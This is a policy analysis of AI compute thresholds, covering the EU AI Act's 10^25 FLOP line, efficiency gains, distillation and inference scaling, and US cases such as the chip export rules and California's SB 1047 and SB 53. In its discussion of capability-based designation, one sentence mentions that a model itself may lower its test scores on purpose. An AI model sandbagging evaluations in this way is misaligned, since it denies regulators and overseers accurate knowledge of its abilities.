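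However, the definition may not be the best guide to danger. A model that can give someone serious help with a biological weapon does not become safer when a rival releases a better one. On this view, the threshold should stay where it is for as long as models above it can do real harm, and a growing count just means that more companies can build such models. The main counterargument, from Erben and colleagues, is that society adapts. People find defences, sometimes with the help of newer AI, and a model that was once alarming becomes ordinary.

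Counting the models above the threshold also doesn't show which capable models fall below it. DeepSeek-V3 is on no list of models above 10^25 FLOP, yet R1, which was built on it, attracted worldwide attention for its reasoning. More efficient training and longer reasoning at the time of use could both make such cases more common. The Commission can designate these models individually, but only after someone notices them.

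The two kinds of error also have different consequences. When the threshold catches a model unnecessarily, the provider has to carry out a risk assessment or argue that the model should be exempt, and the AI Office has to read the result. If the threshold misses a dangerous model, the systemic-risk duties do not apply unless the Commission steps in. This is a decent argument for tolerating a fairly long list of models, as long as the AI Office can still read what it receives.

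### Moving the line

In an October 2025 study, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also suggest a review twice a year. The study does not represent the Commission's position.

Raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP is attractive because the largest publicly known training run would again be about five times the threshold, as it was at the end of 2023. The largest known model then, Google's Gemini Ultra, had used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest known run is now Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, or fifty times the current threshold.

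Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would keep the number of covered models down for only about two years. Kumar and Manning forecast that 47 models will pass 10^26 by the end of 2027, about as many as passed 10^25 by the end of 2025. Epoch finds that the compute used to train leading language models grows about fivefold a year, so a threshold meant to track those models needs regular increases.

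A threshold tied to the largest training run would adjust automatically, but developers could not be sure in advance whether a model would fall above it, because that would depend on what competitors were training. A large company could raise the threshold for everyone by announcing a huge run, and a model could fall below it overnight without having changed. Erben and colleagues lean towards continuous assessment by a dedicated body, which avoids some of these problems but needs expert staff.

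The Commission has shown that it can change a compute threshold quickly when the threshold is in guidelines rather than in the Act. The Act does not say how much compute makes a model general-purpose, so the Commission proposed an indicative threshold of 10^22 FLOP in a working paper in April 2025. The European Commission (2025) said there that the guidelines would not be binding and that it would update them as technology changed. It consulted for a month and published the final guidelines on 18 July, with the threshold raised to 10^23 FLOP.

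The new figure corresponds to a model with a billion parameters and a large training set. By the usual formula, that means about 17 trillion tokens:

10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13

The Commission also softened the test. The working paper presumed that a model was general-purpose if it exceeded the compute threshold and could generate text or images. The final guidelines treat meeting both conditions as only an indicative criterion, and they now specify that the model must be able to generate language or turn text into images or video. A model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP can still fall outside the definition if it does only a narrow task, and a model trained with less can still qualify.

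So a tenfold change took about three months. The number was still in a draft and no provider had to rely on it yet, so it was easier to change than a threshold in force. Still, the Commission has had the power to amend the 10^25 threshold since the Act took effect.

*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), published by the news service MLex in April, reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold and that the European Commission had not committed to one. The Digital Omnibus did not change the threshold in July. The Commission's online text of Article 51 still gave 10^25 in late November, and this remains the threshold in December 2026.

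This counts against the threshold, though perhaps more against how it has been maintained. Lawmakers foresaw that the number would become outdated and gave the Commission an easy way to change it, as Kaplow's analysis implies they should. The Commission has not yet changed it, though it may have good reasons to wait, since raising the threshold would release some models from duties that have only just become enforceable.

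The delay will matter more from 2 August 2027. Providers have until then to bring models they placed on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance, and nearly every model on Epoch's list is in that group. If the threshold is still 10^25 on that date, a company that still offers a GPT-4-generation model will have to meet the full systemic-risk duties for it, unless it has persuaded the Commission that they should not apply.

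## Whether training compute still tracks capability

A better threshold would help only if training compute still gives a fair idea of what a model can do. It did when EU negotiators settled on 10^25, but developers have since found several ways to make a model much more capable without a larger training run.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler base their 2024 defence of compute thresholds on a chain of three correlations. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. All three correlations are imperfect. Some abilities appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly, and the harm an ability does depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society has prepared. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

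Compute thresholds have practical advantages. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing how the model works. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. A company that cuts compute to stay under the threshold gets a weaker model unless it also improves its methods. Test scores are easier to manipulate, since a company can choose which tests to run or train a model to do badly on them.

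Heim and Koessler wanted the compute threshold to trigger scrutiny, not to determine how dangerous a model is. A company whose model crossed it would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would determine which safeguards the model needed. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks, even though reaching that number doesn't in itself make a platform dangerous.

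They also expected any weakening of the link to be gradual, a forecast that has held up less well than the rest of their argument. Post-training, everything a developer does to a model after the main training run, could already improve a model as much as five to twenty times more compute would. But they thought it unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" several generations.

### The same ability for less training

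Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. Suppose an ability takes 10^25 FLOP today. After three years at the slowest of those rates it would take

10^25 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP

At Jack Clark's 2024 price of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, the cost of reaching the same ability would drop to about $260,000, even if chips became no cheaper. At the fastest rate, it would take 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP and cost about $32. Nobody has trained a GPT-4-class model for $32, so the fastest rate can hardly describe general ability over several years.

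Even on the lowest estimate, a threshold lowered to keep matching the same capability would fall to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP after four years. That is close to the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission treats as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, so the stricter class would include nearly every general-purpose model.

Much of the saving may come from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of published model recipes and public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes by 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. That is slower than Barnett's range, but these runs were a million times smaller than the EU's threshold,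 and the tests were fairly easy. The usual formula for training compute counts the number of tokens but not their quality, so it does not capture this kind of progress.

A developer can also save compute by starting from an existing model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates the effect of four techniques that could keep a capable model below a threshold.

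| Technique | What the developer does | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model reuse, including distillation | Uses an existing model to help train a new one | Up to about 10 times less training compute |
| Model expansion | Enlarges a trained model and continues training it | 20–76% less training compute |
| Fine-tuning | Trains a finished model further on selected data | About 2% better performance once fine-tuning reaches 14.4% of the original compute |
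| Extra inference | Lets the model do more work on each task | 100 to 1,000 times more inference makes up for about 100 times less training compute |

They warn that these figures come from experiments designed for other purposes. Still, with a tenfold saving from distillation, a model that would take 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch might take only 5 × 10^24, which is half the EU's threshold. If the larger model it is distilled from is also on the EU market, the Act at least covers that one. A chain of models that all stay below the threshold, each distilled from the one before, is harder to cover.

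### Ability that comes after the main training run

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that more advanced AI would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to "reasoning" at the time of use. Pretraining is the main training run, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for comparing the two. It counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

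effective orders of magnitude = pretraining + 0.7 × inference

If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is given 10,000 times the usual inference compute, the rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model should perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about sixty times the EU's threshold, although the model's actual training compute is only a tenth of the threshold.

The 0.7 figure is uncertain. Estimates in the studies behind it range from 0.5 to 1, which would put the same model anywhere between 10^26 and 10^28. Pistillo and Villalobos report similar figures, but Ord draws partly on earlier work by Villalobos, so the two sets of figures are not independent.

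Extra inference is also cheap enough to worry about. Generating a thousand tokens from a model with 100 billion parameters, at ten thousand times the usual compute, takes about 2 × 10^18 operations. That costs roughly $1.40 in chip time at Clark's prices, though chips usually run less efficiently when they generate text. No company would spend that on every trivial chatbot question, but someone with a few important problems easily could.

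Extra inference compute helps with some tasks more than others. Ord expects the largest gains on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and notes that many techniques reach a plateau that no amount of extra inference can overcome. When he wrote, models were already able to use more compute before reaching a plateau. OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as the smaller o1-mini.

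The best evidence on post-training is the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which Pachocki (2026) published in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It was measured before any reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, makes a cleaner comparison between GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

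Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-4.5, for which OpenAI did scale up pretraining, disappointed many people. For OpenAI at least, post-training did roughly what Heim and Koessler thought it would not. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, which may distort the comparison. The gains also depend on the test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around when reasoning models arrived, but not on an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

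None of this brought OpenAI's leading models below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 was already at about twice that, and Epoch lists o3 as above it. Compute has become a poor guide to which of these large models is more capable, but it still separates them from the many small ones. The threshold works less well for models such as DeepSeek's R1, which was trained with less than half that much compute.

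The EU also made a better choice than Heim and Koessler about what to count. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, since fine-tuning typically used about 1% as much compute as pretraining. The Act's preamble also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, so a developer that uses a lot of compute for reinforcement learning moves closer to the threshold. This broader count looks more useful now than it did in 2024, because the later stages of training took about a fifth of R1's compute.

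### Pretraining speeds up again

Pretraining loss for OpenAI's models had been nearly flat, but it began to fall faster in early 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analyses OpenAI's data on 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same withheld sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token had been rising by about 2% a year and is now rising by about 17%.

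Under the usual scaling laws, each further drop in loss takes a larger multiple of compute than the last. So OpenAI must have used far more compute, got far more out of each operation, or both. A compute threshold still works well when developers use more compute, since larger runs put models further above it, but greater efficiency makes it less effective. The loss figures alone are not enough to determine how much each factor contributed.

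gw (2026), a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, argues in reply to METR in *gw's Shortform* that the jump fits events people already knew about. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep rise is partly a catch-up and may not continue. Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this. Less than a year of data is too little to extrapolate far from, but it looks premature to conclude that pretraining had stopped mattering.

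### Too many models or too few

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, predicted that fixed thresholds would fail because the relationship between compute and performance changes too quickly for anyone to know where to set them. She notes that the policies that adopted thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 never justified either figure. She also lists small models that beat much larger ones, such as Aya 23 8B, which easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many parameters.

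These comparisons are weaker than they look because they concern parameters, and a small model can use a lot of training compute if it is trained on enough text. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, observed that frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. The comparisons don't contradict this, because many large models can be mediocre while the best ones are still large.

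Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked the purpose of a compute threshold, which is to serve as a first filter that needs to be only roughly right. That is a good defense when the threshold catches harmless models, but not when it misses dangerous ones.

The two errors have different causes. A fixed threshold catches more ordinary models over time because companies can afford larger training runs, as Kumar and Manning forecast. It misses capable small models because of better algorithms, distillation and inference-time compute. Raising the threshold fixes the first error but worsens the second, and lowering it does the reverse. R1's training compute, for example, is 2.4 times below the present threshold but would be 24 times below the 10^26 that the study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre recommends.

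The Act does not distinguish between these errors. It cites more efficient hardware as a reason to amend the threshold. Heim and Koessler suspect this reflects a misunderstanding, because cheaper chips change who can afford to train a model but not what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can do.

Hooker proposes a threshold that moves each year to a set percentile of newly released models, together with a risk index combining several measures. A percentile based on compute would keep the list of covered models short, but developers would face the same uncertainty as under a threshold tied to the largest training run. An index could catch a small, capable model. But someone would have to choose the measures and their weights, and companies near the cutoff would have strong reason to dispute those choices.

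### What it costs to catch the small ones

Pistillo and Villalobos would keep the compute threshold but add back the compute a developer saved by reusing or expanding models. They recommend assuming savings of up to tenfold for reused models and 20–76% for expanded ones. For the United States, they proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, but President Trump has since revoked the order they wanted to amend.

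Correcting for the compute that expansion saves makes the rule less certain. Any engineer could apply the original rule with a calculator, but the corrected figure depends on a debatable estimate of how well the technique worked. Suppose a company expands a model and uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP in all. If expansion saved 20%, the corrected figure is 6.3 × 10^24, well under the EU's threshold of 10^25. If it saved 76%, the figure is 2.1 × 10^25, about twice the threshold.

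Another option is effective compute, the amount of compute a model would have needed with older methods to perform as well as it does. It accounts for algorithmic progress directly, but researchers disagree about how and when to measure performance. Nobody can know the result before training, and an outsider needs confidential information to check it. Heim and Koessler recommended that regulators not use it for now.

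Pretraining loss is the most developed version of this idea. Pachocki wants companies to agree on common limits based partly on it. A company would not go past a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing the company's loss curve, but he listed drawbacks to using loss as a limit. The most obvious is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that Anthropic worries a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Loss figures also depend on the test text and on how a company splits text into tokens, so Mowshowitz doubts that regulators could easily compare them across companies.

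The EU could instead rely on its existing power to designate a model for its capabilities. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, the law firm Fenwick points out that a distilled student model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP may still belong in the stricter class if benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities. Designation is the most direct but slowest way to cover a model that the compute threshold misses. Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. Small changes in a test's wording can alter the results, and a company or even the model itself may lower the score on purpose. Testing also cannot begin until training is under way, so the developer cannot plan for the duties as it can with a compute threshold.

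Ord considers a lower threshold for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference, for example 10^24 FLOP for these models and 10^26 for the rest. He concedes that this would be more complicated and leave fewer clear boundaries, since someone has to decide which kinds of post-training count. The same hundredfold reduction would lower the EU's threshold to 10^23, and the stricter class would again include most general-purpose models. Reasoning is now so common among leading models that the lower threshold would soon be the main one.

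Lawmakers have so far avoided regulating by inference compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) found that none of the compute-threshold regimes it surveyed attached any duty to inference. It covered only three, which were the AI Act, the revoked American order, and an emerging British code without statutory force. The AI Act's duties continue after training, since providers must report serious incidents, but no amount of inference can trigger them.

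As Ord says, a training threshold regulates dangerous objects, while an inference threshold would depend on how someone uses them. A regulator would therefore need information about individual uses, and collecting it would intrude on privacy far more than counting training runs does. Ansari rates fifteen of twenty possible methods of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference as already supported by commercial technology, but only if the company running the model cooperates. None is adequate against a well-resourced state, and methods that work through a cloud platform are less effective when people run open models on their own hardware.

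Barnett suggests that dangerous amounts of inference may need large clusters of chips, which governments could still monitor. Such monitoring might catch a model attacking thousands of targets at once, but it would not catch the $1.40 question, which takes the equivalent of about forty minutes on one chip.

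## Case histories of US rules that were withdrawn, replaced or designed around

US officials have used compute thresholds to decide which models developers must report, and similar thresholds to decide which chips companies may export. They have had more trouble keeping these rules in place than the EU has had keeping its threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Repealed and evaded rules are better documented than rules that work quietly, so the best-known American cases probably make AI rules look more fragile than they are. One election also ended or changed several of these rules at once, so those cases are not independent tests of a design. Such cases can show why a particular rule ended, but not how often rules of its type fail.

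### Executive Order 14110 and its reporting duty

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) required the Commerce Department to collect ongoing reports from companies developing very powerful models. The reports had to cover a company's training plans, how it protected the model's weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned), and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for keeping industry ready to supply the military.

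The reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. These thresholds were temporary, and the Commerce Secretary was supposed to replace them and then update the new ones regularly.

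Commerce surveyed companies in January 2024 and proposed a lasting reporting system that September in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would notify the department every quarter of large training runs planned for the next six months, then answer its questions within 30 days. The proposal also kept the thresholds up to date, much as the order had intended. It left the threshold for models at 10^26, but for clusters it raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the condition that all machines sit in one data centre.

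The order lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, along with 77 other presidential actions. The statement of purpose in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) criticises diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy but does not mention AI.

The order was revoked for political reasons, and its legal form made it easy to revoke. The threshold is hard to blame, because Commerce had estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds for models and clusters, and that 10^26 was above "all or virtually all models in use". The first model known to have passed 10^26, Grok-3, came out the month after the revocation. The reporting burden doesn't explain much either. Commerce expected the survey to take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents, which for 15 companies is about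 eight weeks of one person's work each.

The number itself survived, because states later copied 10^26 into their own laws. So did NIST's profile for generative AI.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that brought back part of the idea in a different form. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. It also directs the director of the National Security Agency to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using this section to create mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some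 of the new order's tasks resemble those in the order President Trump had revoked.

The new threshold measures an ability directly, so a small model with unusual hacking skills could qualify. But because the test is classified, a developer cannot work out for itself whether its next model will be covered, as it could with the old threshold of 10^26 operations, and the order does not require it to ask.

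### The rules for federal agencies survived the same election

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memo M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in March 2024. The memo set minimum practices for agencies using AI in ways that affect people's rights or safety. An agency that could not follow them generally had to stop using the system or obtain a waiver.

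The memo lasted about a year. In April 2025 OMB replaced it with M-25-21, which merged the "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into one, "high-impact AI". According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, agencies had 365 days to document their compliance.

| Practice | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Required | Required |
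| Impact assessment | Required | Required |
| Continued monitoring | Required | Required |
| Staff training and human oversight | Required | Required |
| A way to appeal or seek a remedy | For rights-impacting AI | For high-impact AI |
| Consulting the public | For rights-impacting AI | For high-impact AI |
| Specific checks for discrimination | For rights-impacting AI | No longer a separate practice |
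| Telling people about adverse decisions | For rights-impacting AI | No longer a separate practice |
| Letting people opt out in favour of a human | For rights-impacting AI, where practicable | Dropped |

The new memo also kept the requirement that agencies pause any high-impact system that falls short. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* lists this requirement along with a duty to publish waivers and the reasons for them. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes how agencies kept their chief AI officers, governance boards and public inventories of AI uses. At least 57 agencies had appointed chief AI officers by July 2024.

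The deletions follow the new administration's politics fairly closely, and they leave people worse off when an agency's software wrongly denies them a benefit. Most of the process is still intact, however.

*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both memos to a decade of work by campaigners, companies and academics, which fed into the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and from there into the first memo. The legal basis probably helped as well. Both memos cite the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act, so OMB still had statutes to carry out after Executive Order 14110 was revoked. The second memo also cites an order on government AI from President Trump's first term. The memos' duties fall on agencies, so AI developers have less reason to lobby against them than against a duty to report their own training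 runs.

The text of M-25-21 has survived, but that is weak evidence of how carefully agencies test anything. An agency can complete an impact assessment as a formality, as the meat plants did with their hazard analyses.

### Chips built to fit under the limit

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse, for chips that met two conditions. A chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and it had to reach 4,800 on a performance score:

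score = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

The rule required a licence only for chips that met both its computing and data-transfer thresholds. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, met both. It performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gave it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and it exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculates just as fast but exchanges data at 400 gigabytes a second, below the threshold. Nvidia later sold the H800, a similar variant of the faster H100.

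That version of the test lasted about thirteen months. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* that it would drop the data-exchange condition, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. BIS also added "performance density", the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Baker McKenzie explains that BIS wanted to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match one restricted chip. Three chips scoring 1,600 each, for example, add up to 4,800. If each has an area of 200 square millimetres, its density is 8, which is high enough to require a licence.

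| Date | Rule for exports to China | Nvidia chip near the limit |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence if the score is at least 4,800 and data exchange at least 600 GB/s | A800: 4,992, but 400 GB/s |
| October 2023, upper tier | Licence if the score is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more | A800 now covered |
| October 2023, lower tier | Notification or licence if the score is 2,400 to 4,800 with a density of 1.6 to 5.92, or at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2 to 5.92 | H20: about 2,368, density about 2.9 |
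| January 2026 | Licence still needed, but case-by-case review if the score is below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | H200: about 15,800 and 4,800 GB/s |

Export Compliance Daily quotes BIS as saying that chips below the 2022 limits had still been useful for training advanced AI with military uses.

Nvidia responded with the H20, whose score was just over 1% below the lower tier's threshold. It was much slower than an H100 at calculation but could read memory faster, at about 4,000 gigabytes a second. Memory speed matters a great deal for inference, when a trained model is generating text. BIS had written its limits with training in mind, and they allowed a chip that was good for inference just as reasoning models were making inference more valuable.

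In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need an export licence for the H20 and for any chip matching its memory or data-exchange speed. By July the government was promising to grant those licences. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a considerably better chip, in return for a 25% fee to the government, JD Supra reports.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) carried out that decision on 15 January 2026. The H200 scores more than three times the old 4,800 limit. It still needs a licence, but BIS no longer presumes it will refuse one. The exporter must show that American customers won't have to wait, keep shipments to China and Macau to at most half of what it ships in the United States, and have an independent American laboratory test the chips. A parallel tariff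 explains the fee. According to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), foreign-made chips would presumably incur a 25% duty when they enter the United States before export to China.

Technology overtook the chip limits in 2022 and 2023 because Nvidia designed chips to get around them. It could cut the one feature in the rule and still give customers most of what they wanted. A compute threshold for models is less exposed to this kind of redesign, because a developer that cuts training compute usually gives up some ability. The changes from late 2025 owe much more to trade policy than to technology, since the H200 had not become less useful to China's military.

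BIS also revised its rule faster than the European Commission has updated its 10^25 compute threshold. BIS put the 2022 rule into effect before inviting comments. It received 43, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) answered the general ones and those about advanced chips. BIS argued that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. Export control law exempts BIS from the usual duty to consult before making a rule. Kaplow's analysis favours this kind of easy rewriting, but the same exemption allowed BIS to relax the policy just as quickly in 2026.

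### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued a much broader rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. It sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies and partners could buy advanced chips under an exception, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Most other countries faced caps on chip purchases, which could rise if providers met security standards or a government reached an agreement with Washington. Countries under arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, remained shut out. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, which it identified by a compute threshold, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

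Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) called the requirements burdensome and said they would offend dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The bureau told its officers not to enforce the rule and promised to formally rescind and replace it.

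Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent a rule for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March. The official agenda had said the rule would rescind portions of the Diffusion Rule. Freifeld (2026) in Reuters quotes a former official who attributed the withdrawal to disagreement within the administration. People who had seen a draft of the planned replacement thought that it, too, was quite burdensome.

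BIS abandoned the caps because of politics and expected cost. The older limits on individual chips survived, and BIS issued new warnings about Chinese chips and smuggling the same day. Nobody knows whether the caps would have worked, because no exporter ever had to comply with them.

### Colorado replaced its law before it applied

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, became law in May 2024. It aimed to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Companies that built or used these systems would have had to take reasonable care against discrimination, and those that used them would also have needed a risk-management programme and regular impact assessments.

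Colorado's AI law was on the books for two years and never took effect. Legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026, but industry continued to object. President Trump also criticised the law by name in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* describes a legal challenge in federal court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a judge there temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the old law was due to start.

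- **Dropped:** the "high-risk" category and the broad governance framework built on it, including the risk-management programmes.
- **Kept:** transparency, notice to consumers, record-keeping and human review, as Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* sets out.
- **Added:** a provision that cancels contract terms shifting liability for a company's own discriminatory use of these tools, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

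Colorado's new law covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences important decisions about people. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) defines this as technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce outputs such as rankings and scores. That definition sounds wider than "artificial intelligence", so Colorado seems to have cut the duties without greatly narrowing the range of technology covered.

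Expected cost and political pressure explain the replacement of Colorado's 2024 AI law better than technical change does, since no new kind of model had made the law unworkable. The two causes are hard to separate because the companies facing the cost supply much of the pressure. The law's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026) that it had been "pretty aggressive" and that he was perhaps ahead of his time. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, 2026), though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by xAI could delay it.

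### From California's veto to audits in Illinois

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down completely, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk. They would also have needed a written safety plan and a yearly outside audit.

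Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. The first argument is a common technical objection to compute thresholds.

Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold. This suggests that the threshold was not the main problem with SB 1047. The bills differed mostly in the duties they imposed. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents, but does not specify which safeguards to use or when to hold back a model. Cost and industry opposition therefore look like better explanations of the veto than technology, although an expert panel that Newsom convened between the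 veto and the signing had also recommended greater transparency.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Vetoed September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Starts January 2027 | Starts January 2027 |
| Fullest duties apply to | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training cost | Developers above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in yearly revenue | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
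| Main approach | Prescribed safeguards and a safety plan | Published framework | Published framework | Published framework |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Required |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |

New York made a similar change within a single law, the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble California's law, and the amendments removed the ban.

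The revenue condition considerably narrows the group of companies that face the fullest duties. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, but far fewer companies will have enough revenue to qualify. The condition spares universities and small firms, even as large training runs become cheaper. However, revenue indicates what a company can afford, not whether its model is dangerous. A start-up with billions from investors and no product to sell could train a leading model and face only the lighter duties. The revenue condition also does not help catch capable models trained with little compute, since a developer must meet both the revenue and compute conditions.

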